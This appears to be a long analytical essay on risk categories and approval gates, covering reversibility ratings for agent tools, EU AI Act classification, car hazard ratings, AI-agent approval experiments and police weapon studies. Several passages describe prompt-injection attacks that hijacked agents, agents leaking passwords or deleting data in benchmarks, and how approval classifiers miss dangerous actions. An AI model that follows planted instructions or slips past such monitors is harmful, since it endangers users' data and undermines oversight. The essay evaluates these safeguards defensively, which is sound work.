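The scores were a matter of judgment, because even an exact calculation can't settle how bad one harm is compared with another. HIV had a severity of 100,000, and the Epstein–Barr virus, which most people carry without serious illness, had 100. Because Epstein–Barr was much more common among donors, its calculated risk was 90, compared with 0.1 for HIV. Someone who considered an HIV infection a million times as bad as an Epstein–Barr infection, instead of a thousand times, would rank HIV as the greater risk.

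### Small harms that add up

The fuel leak also shows how small harms can add up. Each one-ounce spill really is negligible, so a rule that judges one spill at a time will allow every one. Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international standard on risk assessment describes the same limitation in risk matrices, whose users can't work out how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one.

Sometimes the harms add up, as with the fuel or with a large payment that someone splits into several small ones. In other cases, the last action does nearly all the damage. If a company has three copies of a database and an agent deletes two, anyone can restore them from the third. Deleting the third copy destroys the data, although the command is no different. A rule that classifies deleting a copy as "reversible" would therefore misclassify the third deletion.

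Small probabilities accumulate too. If an action has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does so reaches 63% after 10,000 actions. An approver who sees each action separately could reasonably allow all of them.

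The obvious remedy is to limit the total as well as each action. A company could let an agent delete files freely until it has deleted 500 in a day, or until only one copy of something is left. But somebody has to decide which actions count toward the same total, and the system has to track that total across sessions and agents.

Labeling a weapon as mild can also lead people to use it more often. Suppose a police force shoots at people 100 times a year and 30 of them die. It then buys a weapon that kills 0.5% of the people it hits. If officers use the new weapon only in those 100 cases, the expected number of deaths falls from 30 to 0.5 a year. But if they regard the weapon as safe and use it on 10,000 people a year, the expected number is 50, even if they never fire a gun again. Expected deaths exceed the original 30 once officers use the new weapon more than 6,000 times a year.

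The label is still true, because each use of the new weapon is 60 times less likely to kill, but it doesn't show how many uses replace a shooting and how many replace a conversation. Some of the extra uses may prevent injuries to officers or bystanders, so more use isn't always bad. Similarly, removing a permission prompt makes it easier for an AI agent to act, and users may respond by giving the agent more work, which increases both the benefits and the number of failures.

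### When a category would predict harm well

A category predicts harm best when the losses within it are similar, or at least have an enforced maximum, such as a limit on an agent's total spending. The label "low-cost purchase" doesn't cap total spending, because it doesn't limit the number of purchases.

The placing rule also has to be more accurate where the categories differ more in severity. In the invented example, a grave failure costs 200 times as much as a mild one, so if 0.5% of the ungated actions are really grave, they do about as much harm as all the others together. If the losses were $100 and $50, the same error rate would hardly matter.

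A category predicts expected harm only if differences in probability don't cancel out differences in severity. If the grave actions in the example failed only 0.005% of the time, their expected loss would be 50 cents each, the same as for the mild ones. The category could still be useful to a company that can absorb thousands of $50 losses but would go bankrupt after a few $10,000 losses.

Finally, the actions have to take place under the conditions the category assumes. A sedative's safety in a hospital depends on a measured dose and a doctor watching the patient's breathing, and a deletion is reversible only while a backup exists. When the number of uses or the conditions change, the old loss figures no longer apply, and somebody has to measure the harm again.

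## Whether raters put the same thing in the same category

In the invented example, miscategorizing one in every thousand ungated actions cost the company more than all the grave actions it reviewed. A real company can count such mistakes only if somebody knows the right category for each action. Researchers therefore often measure how frequently different raters choose the same category, which is easier.

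### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of items that two raters put in the same category. It can be misleadingly high when one category is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, label the same 100 tool calls.

| | B: reversible | B: irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| A: reversible | 84 | 6 |
| A: irreversible | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 calls. But each reviewer labels 90% of the calls reversible, so two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

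$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The low value here should worry anyone who wants a gate on irreversible actions. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 16 calls that at least one of them considered irreversible.

If each call has one right label, at least one reviewer is wrong in every disagreement, so these reviewers make at least 12 mistakes between them. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a false belief. Two reviewers who believe that a nightly backup works will both label a deletion reversible, and both will be wrong if the backup stopped working a month ago.

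A program can also classify consistently and still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on the classifier that applies their reversibility classes, and it gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules that the classifier follows, so the checks could not have exposed a bad rule.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's study, dated November 17, 2026, also compares different ways of classifying the same tools. With help from AI, they drafted a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's rating matched the registry for 75 tools (51%). Sufi rated 67 as harder to undo than the registry did, and six as easier to undo.

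They also worked out which class each tool's MCP labels imply. They could do this for 481 tools, and the labels led to a different class for 118 of them (25%).

| Class | Tools in the registry | Same class in Sufi's review | Same class from the tool's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 28 of 34 | 280 of 303 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 of 31 | 7 of 28 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 13 |
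| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 11 of 33 | 3 of 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 30 of 34 | 73 of 98 |

Tools usually kept their class at either end of the scale but not in the middle. Of the 31 tools in R1, Sufi moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 is the last class in which the agent may act without asking, so under Sufi's ratings it could no longer use those 30 tools without asking.

The overall match rate depends heavily on the sample, which included every tool in R1 and R2. The three middle classes make up 55% of the sample but only 16% of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate from 51% to about 74%.

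Waghmare and Sufi stress that neither figure measures agreement between independent raters. The only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor. Sufi gave the first nine ratings interactively, one of them after an AI recommendation, and approved the other 139 in batches after an AI proposed them. The review therefore mostly compares one set of AI-assisted labels with another. At least one proposal was wrong, because it left out that a tool for searching a web page can also write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned a study with three raters but didn't carry it out, and they report no kappa for the review.

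The comparison with tool labels is a little more informative, because the labels come from the tools' suppliers. Exact agreement is 75%, but kappa is only 0.55 because so many of the tools only read data. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since no combination of MCP labels means "compensable". Judged against the registry, the labels would cause unnecessary prompts for 41 tools and skip a needed prompt for 20, including 14 in R4. But the registry is a draft, so some of these differences may be errors in the registry.

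### Why raters disagree about undoing

Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders have seen the result, who can carry out the recovery, and whether a rater should allow for possible failures. Their recovery tests show how much such assumptions matter.

The file test showed that restoring a saved copy can erase a colleague's later edit. If the agent changes a delivery date and a colleague then corrects a price elsewhere in the file, restoring the copy brings back both the old date and the old price.

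The study also tried two safer methods. One restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. This kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, unless both had changed the same line, in which case it stopped and left the file as it was.

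A rater who pictures a private file with a saved copy would choose R1, while one who pictures a shared document might choose R3, because a person may have to sort out the conflicting edits. Both would be applying the definitions correctly.

The same problem arose in git. Undoing an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes) restored everything the study measured. If the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it lost git's record of the pending merge. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, undoing "the last commit" removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's.

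The agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and the researchers then deleted it. This normally returned the database to its earlier state. If somebody had added a row to the table before the deletion, that row was erased too. A test that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a successful recovery, because the two states were identical.

In the study's tests, whether half-written text survived closing and reopening a tab depended on the web page and the browser. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If the page had saved every change, all the text came back in each browser. The registry lists closing a tab as R3, and Sufi rated closing the browser R4, but a page that saves every change could justify R1.

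These tests used small, made-up files and pages chosen to check particular claims. They show that the exceptions exist, but not how common they are.

Sometimes the schemes classify the same action differently. *Revisable by Design* lists a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Two raters who each applied their own scheme correctly could therefore disagree about sending an email, one of the most common things an office agent does.

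### Whether visiting a web page is only reading

When raters disagree about an action's class, the class chosen can determine whether an approval gate stops an attack. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted where different rules would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered planted instructions meant to hijack it. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

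| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Same guard, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard treats any action that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. Visiting a web page counts as such an action because the address the agent requests can contain private information. All 11 additional catches depend on counting web visits this way, so if a rater had classed them as harmless reading, the guard would have missed those attacks.

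The guard seems worthwhile, since it added only nine requests across all the harmless runs. But a replay can't show whether an approver would have refused the actions, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The recordings also come from only one model.

### Sorting systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts whole systems by intended use, so its raters don't need to know what each action will affect. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or some other kinds of AI system. Most other systems are low-risk and face few obligations.

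appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, sorted 106 business systems under drafts of the law. It classed 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited. It could not settle the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

Some business functions were easy to classify. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. But seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. One source of doubt was whether a company that must by law look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" a public authority, which could make its software a law enforcement system. Missing information about some systems, as well as the drafts themselves, contributed to the unclear cases, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk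 Classification Database*. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which had computer scientists and lawyers sort German AI systems under the first draft, also found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

A newer and larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final law. It categorized each product from 628 German startups by a vote of five language models, and two reviewers checked the results. It could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, about 25% had at least one high-risk product, 26% had only transparency obligations and 48% were low-risk. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

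The two studies sorted different kinds of systems with different methods, so the fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the final law is easier to apply. The models' category matched the final one for 89.6% of the startups. This probably overstates how often people and models would agree independently, because the reviewers saw the models' answer first. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models had chosen high-risk and the reviewers chose low-risk. The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

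Many of the hard cases depended on where a customer would use the product. Software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines, which are critical infrastructure. A shift planner could be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

A 2026 amendment gave companies more time to resolve these questions. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

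### Car hazards and medication errors

Car engineers rate hazards under the safety standard ISO 26262. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains its three scores. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (fatal injuries), and exposure runs from 0 (the driving situation almost never occurs) to 4 (it occurs very often). Controllability describes how well an average driver could avoid the harm, and 3 is the worst score. If no score is zero, the sum of the scores sets the safety level. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

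Small disagreements therefore have large effects. Suppose two engineers rate a fault that could be fatal while the car is reversing. Krisper points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or its share of driving time. Drivers reverse on most trips, but only for a few seconds. If both engineers give the highest scores for severity and controllability, but one scores exposure as 4 and the other as 2, the first puts the fault at level D and the second at level B.

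*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that the ratings rest on experts' skills and mental models. Even with tables of exposure data, different experts give different ratings, and the same expert may not give the same rating twice. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reports problems with validity and reliability in aviation and the process industry as well.

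*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on car hazard analysis, used a more careful labeling process than most. Its raters first practiced on the definitions and difficult examples. Two safety engineers then reviewed each item independently, and adjudication settled the labels. A last check confirmed that the three scores led to the right safety level. That check catches arithmetic mistakes, but it would miss a wrong severity score if the level followed correctly from it.

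Hospitals have the advantage of grading medication errors after any harm has happened. A widely used American index runs from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. Raters can easily tell whether a patient died, but they may disagree about whether the drug or the illness caused the death. The middle categories are also hard to apply because they separate patients who only needed monitoring from those who needed treatment, and cautious doctors may treat a patient who would have recovered anyway.

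### Easy lines, hard lines and clearer definitions

A gate usually depends on one boundary between categories, so disagreements matter most when raters put the same item on different sides of it. Regrouping Waghmare and Sufi's data shows how often they did so at three possible boundaries.

| Line | Crossed in Sufi's review, of 148 | Crossed by tool labels, of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing (R0) or changes something (R1–R4) | 7 (5%) | 35 (7%) |
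| May act alone (R0–R1) or must ask (R2–R4) | 38 (26%) | 61 (13%) |
| Recoverable or compensable (R0–R3) or irreversible (R4) | 39 (26%) | 106 (22%) |

The line between reading and changing is by far the easiest to draw. The line between reversible and irreversible changes is hard because, although tools in R4 usually stayed there, Sufi moved another 35 tools into that class. This is a problem for the many agent rules that require human approval only for irreversible actions. Requiring approval before every change would be easier to apply consistently, but in the replay it produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run.

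Clearer definitions seem to help people feel more certain, but there is little evidence that they improve agreement. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online tool for classifying AI systems under the Act. Users opened the definitions and examples more than any other kind of help and generally found the support useful, but 21 of the 67 who worked unobserved had difficulty with particular questions. The study measured users' confidence, not whether they chose the right category or agreed with each other.

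It also found that wording can mislead people even when the terms are defined. When answering the tool's question about whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, several users thought about how somebody might misuse it, which often led them to the wrong category. "Safety component", a term that helps decide whether a system is high-risk, was difficult partly because other EU laws define it differently. An engineer who knew the definition from machinery law could misclassify a system without noticing.

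In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which use practical examples to make classification more uniform. The guidelines may help with common cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

For agents, Waghmare and Sufi suggest recording more of the context and conditions behind each class. A record might state that a saved copy exists, that the agent can restore it and that nobody else has edited the file. Two raters who disagreed could then see which condition they disputed, and a program could check some of the conditions before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi haven't tested whether such records would increase agreement between raters. They propose a study in which several raters work from the same evidence and assumptions and submit their ratings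 before discussing them.

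## Controlled experiments with approvers, commands and Tasers

Two raters can disagree about an action because they picture different circumstances. An experiment can hold the circumstances constant, so researchers can see what the action does and whether an approver stops it.

### The same command in two projects

Programmers often type "make clean && make" to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a project where the command deletes only temporary files with one where it deletes the source code and the version history. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, and a rule that sorts commands by type would put both in the same category.

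Wu and colleagues built an approval system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command in the sandbox and records its effects, such as changed files, reads of protected files and attempts to connect to the internet. A language model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason. In one test, a database update also deleted three tables. The model detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update the user wanted.

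The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an agent does harm, such as leaking a password, if it carries out a believable request carelessly. The second has 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. Both versions have the same request and command, but in the dangerous one, the program that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Blocking a harmless twin is always a mistake, so the twins show whether an approver recognizes danger or just blocks a lot.

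| Approach | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous twins that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Five systems that judge the text | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The SABER percentages cover only tasks that received a final verdict in every system. The published rates for each type of harm imply 580 such tasks.

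The twins are the more informative test. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one harmless twin out of 102. Given the conversation but no report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Having a model predict the effects by reading the files cut harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. An approver that has to guess the effects can prevent most harm by blocking many harmless commands too, but it needs to see the effects to block selectively.

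The 1.0% figure probably understates how much Caper disrupts work when the danger is less obvious. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval. Many of those blocks were presumably correct, since every SABER task is risky.

Caper's advantage also varied with the type of harm. Compared with no approval, it cut information leaks from 27.2% of the relevant tasks to 4.3%, and code tampering from 16.7% to 2.6%. But it only cut data destruction from 27.3% to 14.3%, and Claude Code's auto mode did slightly better, at 13.0%. Data destruction may be harder to prevent because an approver who can see exactly what a command deleted still has to judge whether the user wanted it deleted.

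### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring the saved copy undoes changes to files in the sandbox. It can't take back a password the command has already sent to a stranger or reverse a change on someone else's server, because those effects happen during the trial run, before the approver decides. Caper therefore turns off the network and only records attempts to use it. That works for building a program, but not for an agent whose job is to send email. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs, so one harmless run doesn't prove it is safe.

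YoloFS lets the agent act first, then shows it a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In the dangerous twins, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. An undo option helps only if someone uses it, which is also a weakness of tiers that let an agent act first and notify someone afterwards. The test put YoloFS at a disadvantage by leaving out the person who, in normal use, reviews the accumulated changes before they become final.

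The comparison with auto mode also needs some caution. Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't show how well auto mode works with its usual model. They also built the twin tasks themselves and corrected what they considered errors in SABER's scoring. Caper still had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

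The choice of agent may matter more than the choice of approver. Without any approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of its SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for the agent in the main tests, a much larger difference than any approver made.

### Scoring a plan by its least reversible step

*POLAR* tests a gate that predicts whether an action is reversible without running it. People write down in advance which tools can undo which others. Before an agent changes a booking or an order, the gate searches for a series of steps that would undo the change. It gives the plan the score of its least reversible step, so a plan whose steps score 1, 0.9 and 0 gets a 0. The gate blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. A purchase with a 10% cancellation fee, which scores 0.9, would go ahead.

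The experiment used six language models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, retailer and telecom company, with 150 attempts for each pairing of model and company. The gate raised the average reward, a score for doing the task correctly, in eight of the 18 pairings. For the airline, it raised the reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but lowered it by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. In the retail tasks, one of the strong models' average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations in these tasks, which are irreversible under its definitions but are also ordinary reasons for contacting a shop.

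These rewards don't measure prevented harm, because nobody recorded which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have hurt anyone. In a further test with one of the weaker models, the researchers removed so many of the gate's undo rules that it refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full rules. This raises doubts about the scoring, because when an agent often makes changes it shouldn't, refusing almost everything can score about as well as carefully assessing reversibility.

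### People and a classifier at the same gate

In a test, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 testers' sessions. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A gate that blocked a command if either the tester or the classifier flagged it would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, adding a quick human check behind a classifier would catch very few of the commands the classifier misses.

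Gates also prevent far less loss when the catch rate is this low. In the invented company, an approver who stopped 90% of the failures they reviewed left $80,000 a year in losses from grave actions. At the testers' rate, $691,200 would remain, more than the company loses on all its mild actions.

Real approvers may do better than the testers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know what for. A developer in charge of a live customer database would probably read more carefully and know things about that database that a tester couldn't.

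The testers' block rate fell during long sessions, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command, and testers who got through many prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which is the easiest case for a classifier with rules against dangerous commands. Anthropic gives no rate of false blocks for this study, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Despite the result, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if some people review far more carefully than the testers did.

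### One classifier, very different miss rates

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during real work at the company. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

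In the same tests, missing fewer dangerous actions meant blocking more ordinary ones. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The slower second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic could have had a lower miss rate by accepting about 20 times as many false blocks.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

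In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because only about 0.09% of the attacks succeeded with the permission checks switched off.

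In the most critical test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope or level of risk, like "clean up old branches." They then judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because it doesn't send ordinary edits inside the project to the classifier. Those edits made up 37% of the actions. The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine.

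| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | 89% | No figure |
| 52 real cases at Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | 94% | No figure |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 93% | No figure |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | 30% | 32% |
| Wu and colleagues, twin tasks with a substitute model | 4% | 4% |

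In each of the last two tests, the classifier blocked harmless actions about as often as dangerous ones, so it did no better than chance. This is almost inevitable for the twin tasks, since both versions have the same request and command. The ambiguous requests left unclear how far the user's permission extended, and Anthropic had already found that judging authorization was the classifier's main weakness.

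Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work they tested, and they don't consider the two figures contradictory. That seems right. The tests also used different versions of the classifier, and the independent test dates from April, before Anthropic's later improvements. Still, a company can't learn its own false-negative rate from the table. It would have to test the classifier on requests like those its own staff make.

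### Tasers on patrol

A tier can also change what people do when no approver is involved. Police forces give Tasers to officers who might not carry a gun, partly because a Taser falls in the milder category. Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010), in *Impact of TASERs on Police Use-of-Force Decisions*, used training exercises in a randomized experiment to study how Tasers affect officers' decisions. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, ran a randomized trial on real police patrols in the City of London, the capital's financial district.

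The researchers randomly assigned shifts to have officers with Tasers or no Tasers. The University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked, reports 400 shifts with a Taser and 400 without between June 2016 and June 2017, and counts 5,981 incidents during the study. Ariel's slides for a 2019 seminar, *What Police Wear and Why It Matters*, instead describe 678 shifts over six months.

Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Colleagues on the same shifts who had no Taser used force 19% more often, and the increase across all officers was 23%. "Force" includes handcuffing, physical restraint and irritant spray. Very little of it involved the Taser itself, which officers drew or aimed nine times during the trial and fired twice.

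The additional force did not clearly lead to more harm. The slides list no recorded injuries to suspects, and people made five complaints about officers on Taser shifts and nine about officers on other shifts. Assaults on officers doubled, but only from three to six. If Tasers made no difference and the two kinds of shift were equally busy, nine assaults would still split at least this unevenly about half the time. Ariel and colleagues nevertheless treat the doubling as significant. In *Less than lethal weapons effect* (2020), the social psychologist Benjamin roughly estimated the effect on assaults at 0.18 standard deviations, which is small, and questioned whether it mattered in practice.

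### Why officers might have used more force

Ariel and colleagues explain the results by the "weapons effect", the idea that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, some suspects see the Taser as a threat and become hostile, and officers respond with more force. Ariel argues that if the officers had started the trouble, injuries and complaints would have gone up. He suggests keeping the Taser out of sight, a simple remedy that the trial didn't test.

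The Police Federation of England and Wales disputes this in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. It represents officers and wants anyone who qualifies to be able to carry a Taser. It objects that the City of London force is small and unusual, that nine assaults are too few to support that conclusion, and that officers with Tasers get sent to more dangerous incidents.

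The last objection could explain part of the 48%, because the researchers randomized shifts rather than individual calls. But if dispatchers had only moved the dangerous calls from one officer to another, the other officers on those shifts should have used less force, and the total should have stayed about the same. Instead, the other officers used more force, and the total rose.

Differences between the officers could also explain the increase in force, and the design can't rule this out. Only 58 officers had passed the Taser training, and they normally worked the Taser shifts and not the comparison shifts. If they were already readier to use force, they would have used more of it on those shifts even without Tasers. Having the same officers work shifts both with and without a Taser would have been a cleaner test.

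A single trial can also mislead, as Ariel had seen with body cameras. In his first experiment, in Rialto, California, there were eight uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without. In a later set of 11 tests, the averages were almost equal, at 72.1 with cameras and 70.7 without. Results also depended on whether officers followed the rules about when to record, so the same equipment could reduce force under one policy and increase it under another.

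### Testing the tier itself

The Taser trial shows the value of randomizing the tier as well as testing the weapon. Laboratory measurements of a Taser's current and medical examinations of the people it hits would not reveal a rise in handcuffing by officers who never fired one. Removing permission prompts from an AI agent could similarly lead users to assign riskier work or stop reading the results, and tests of individual commands would not detect either change.

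None of the agent experiments varied the tier in this way. Anthropic compared people with a classifier, and did not compare people who review everything with people who review only grave actions. Reserving prompts for grave actions is supposed to make approvers more attentive, and a fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could randomly assign some users to review every action and others to review only those that appear irreversible, then plant the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command among the actions each group reviews. They should also count the mistakes in actions that the second group never sees, since the harm from those mistakes could outweigh the benefit of closer attention.

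Rare harms are much harder to study experimentally. If one Taser shock in 1,000 killed someone, researchers would need about 3,000 shocks for a 95% chance of observing at least one death. At the City of London's rate of two shocks in 5,981 incidents, 3,000 shocks would take about nine million incidents.

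## Deaths and injuries from weapons in the lower categories

Police officers and soldiers have used nonlethal weapons far more often than any experiment could. In Northern Ireland alone, the British army and the local police fired 124,829 rubber and plastic bullets between 1970 and November 1998, according to Hansard's *Plastic and Rubber Bullets*, a record of written answers in the UK Parliament. However, most records of nonlethal weapon use include injuries but not the shots that hurt nobody.

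### Deaths among people with recorded injuries

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) combined 26 studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. Of the 1,984 injured people in these studies, 53 (3%) died and 300 (15%) were permanently disabled.

The 3% is the share of deaths among people whose injuries reached the medical literature, not the chance that a rubber bullet kills the person it hits. Someone who went home with a bruise would usually not be in the data, and doctors are more likely to publish their worst cases. Haar and colleagues warn that their findings don't allow a precise estimate of how common deaths and injuries are.

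*Less Lethal Projectiles* describes an older study by Millar and colleagues of 90 patients who went to hospitals in Northern Ireland with rubber bullet injuries. Two of them died, or 2.2%, which is close to the share in the larger review. But security forces fired about 33,000 rubber bullets during the study, so the death rate per round was much lower, at one in 16,500, or 0.006%. Many of those rounds presumably hit nobody, so the chance that a hit would kill someone lies somewhere between the two figures.

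The review by Haar and colleagues is more useful for showing what makes a hit dangerous. Head and neck injuries caused about half of the deaths. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 led to permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused a permanent disability. Projectiles containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. Some "rubber bullets" are metal bullets with a rubber coating, so the name of the ammunition is a poor guide to the injuries it causes.

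Physicians for Human Rights' *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2023) reviewed papers published from 2016 to 2021 and counted 2,190 people with injuries from such projectiles, of whom at least 12 died and 945 had permanent disabilities. The share who died was about 0.5%, down from 3% in the earlier review, while the share with disabilities rose from 15% to 43%. Both sets of percentages depend heavily on which weapons and injuries doctors wrote about, and the weapons are unlikely to have become much less deadly and much more disabling at the same time. In the newer papers, metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition that some police forces fire at crowds, caused 82% of the injuries, and about two-thirds of all the injuries were to the eyes.

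The same report found at least 14 deaths from tear gas and other chemical irritants in the medical literature, all from the impact of a canister. That count leaves out people who die trying to escape the gas. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO's *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* (2023) mentions that police use of tear gas at an Indonesian football stadium led to 135 deaths, mostly in a crush as the crowd tried to get out.

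*Charting the Crackdown*, a 2026 study by Physicians for Human Rights and the University of California, Berkeley, examined US protests against immigration enforcement. It used videos, photographs and news reports to verify 412 incidents between June 2025 and May 2026 in which officers misused crowd-control weapons. People had visible or self-reported injuries in 119 of these incidents (29%). The study included only the clearest cases of misuse, as Physicians for Human Rights' *Misuse of Crowd-Control Weapons in the United States* explains, so the 29% isn't an injury rate for the weapons.

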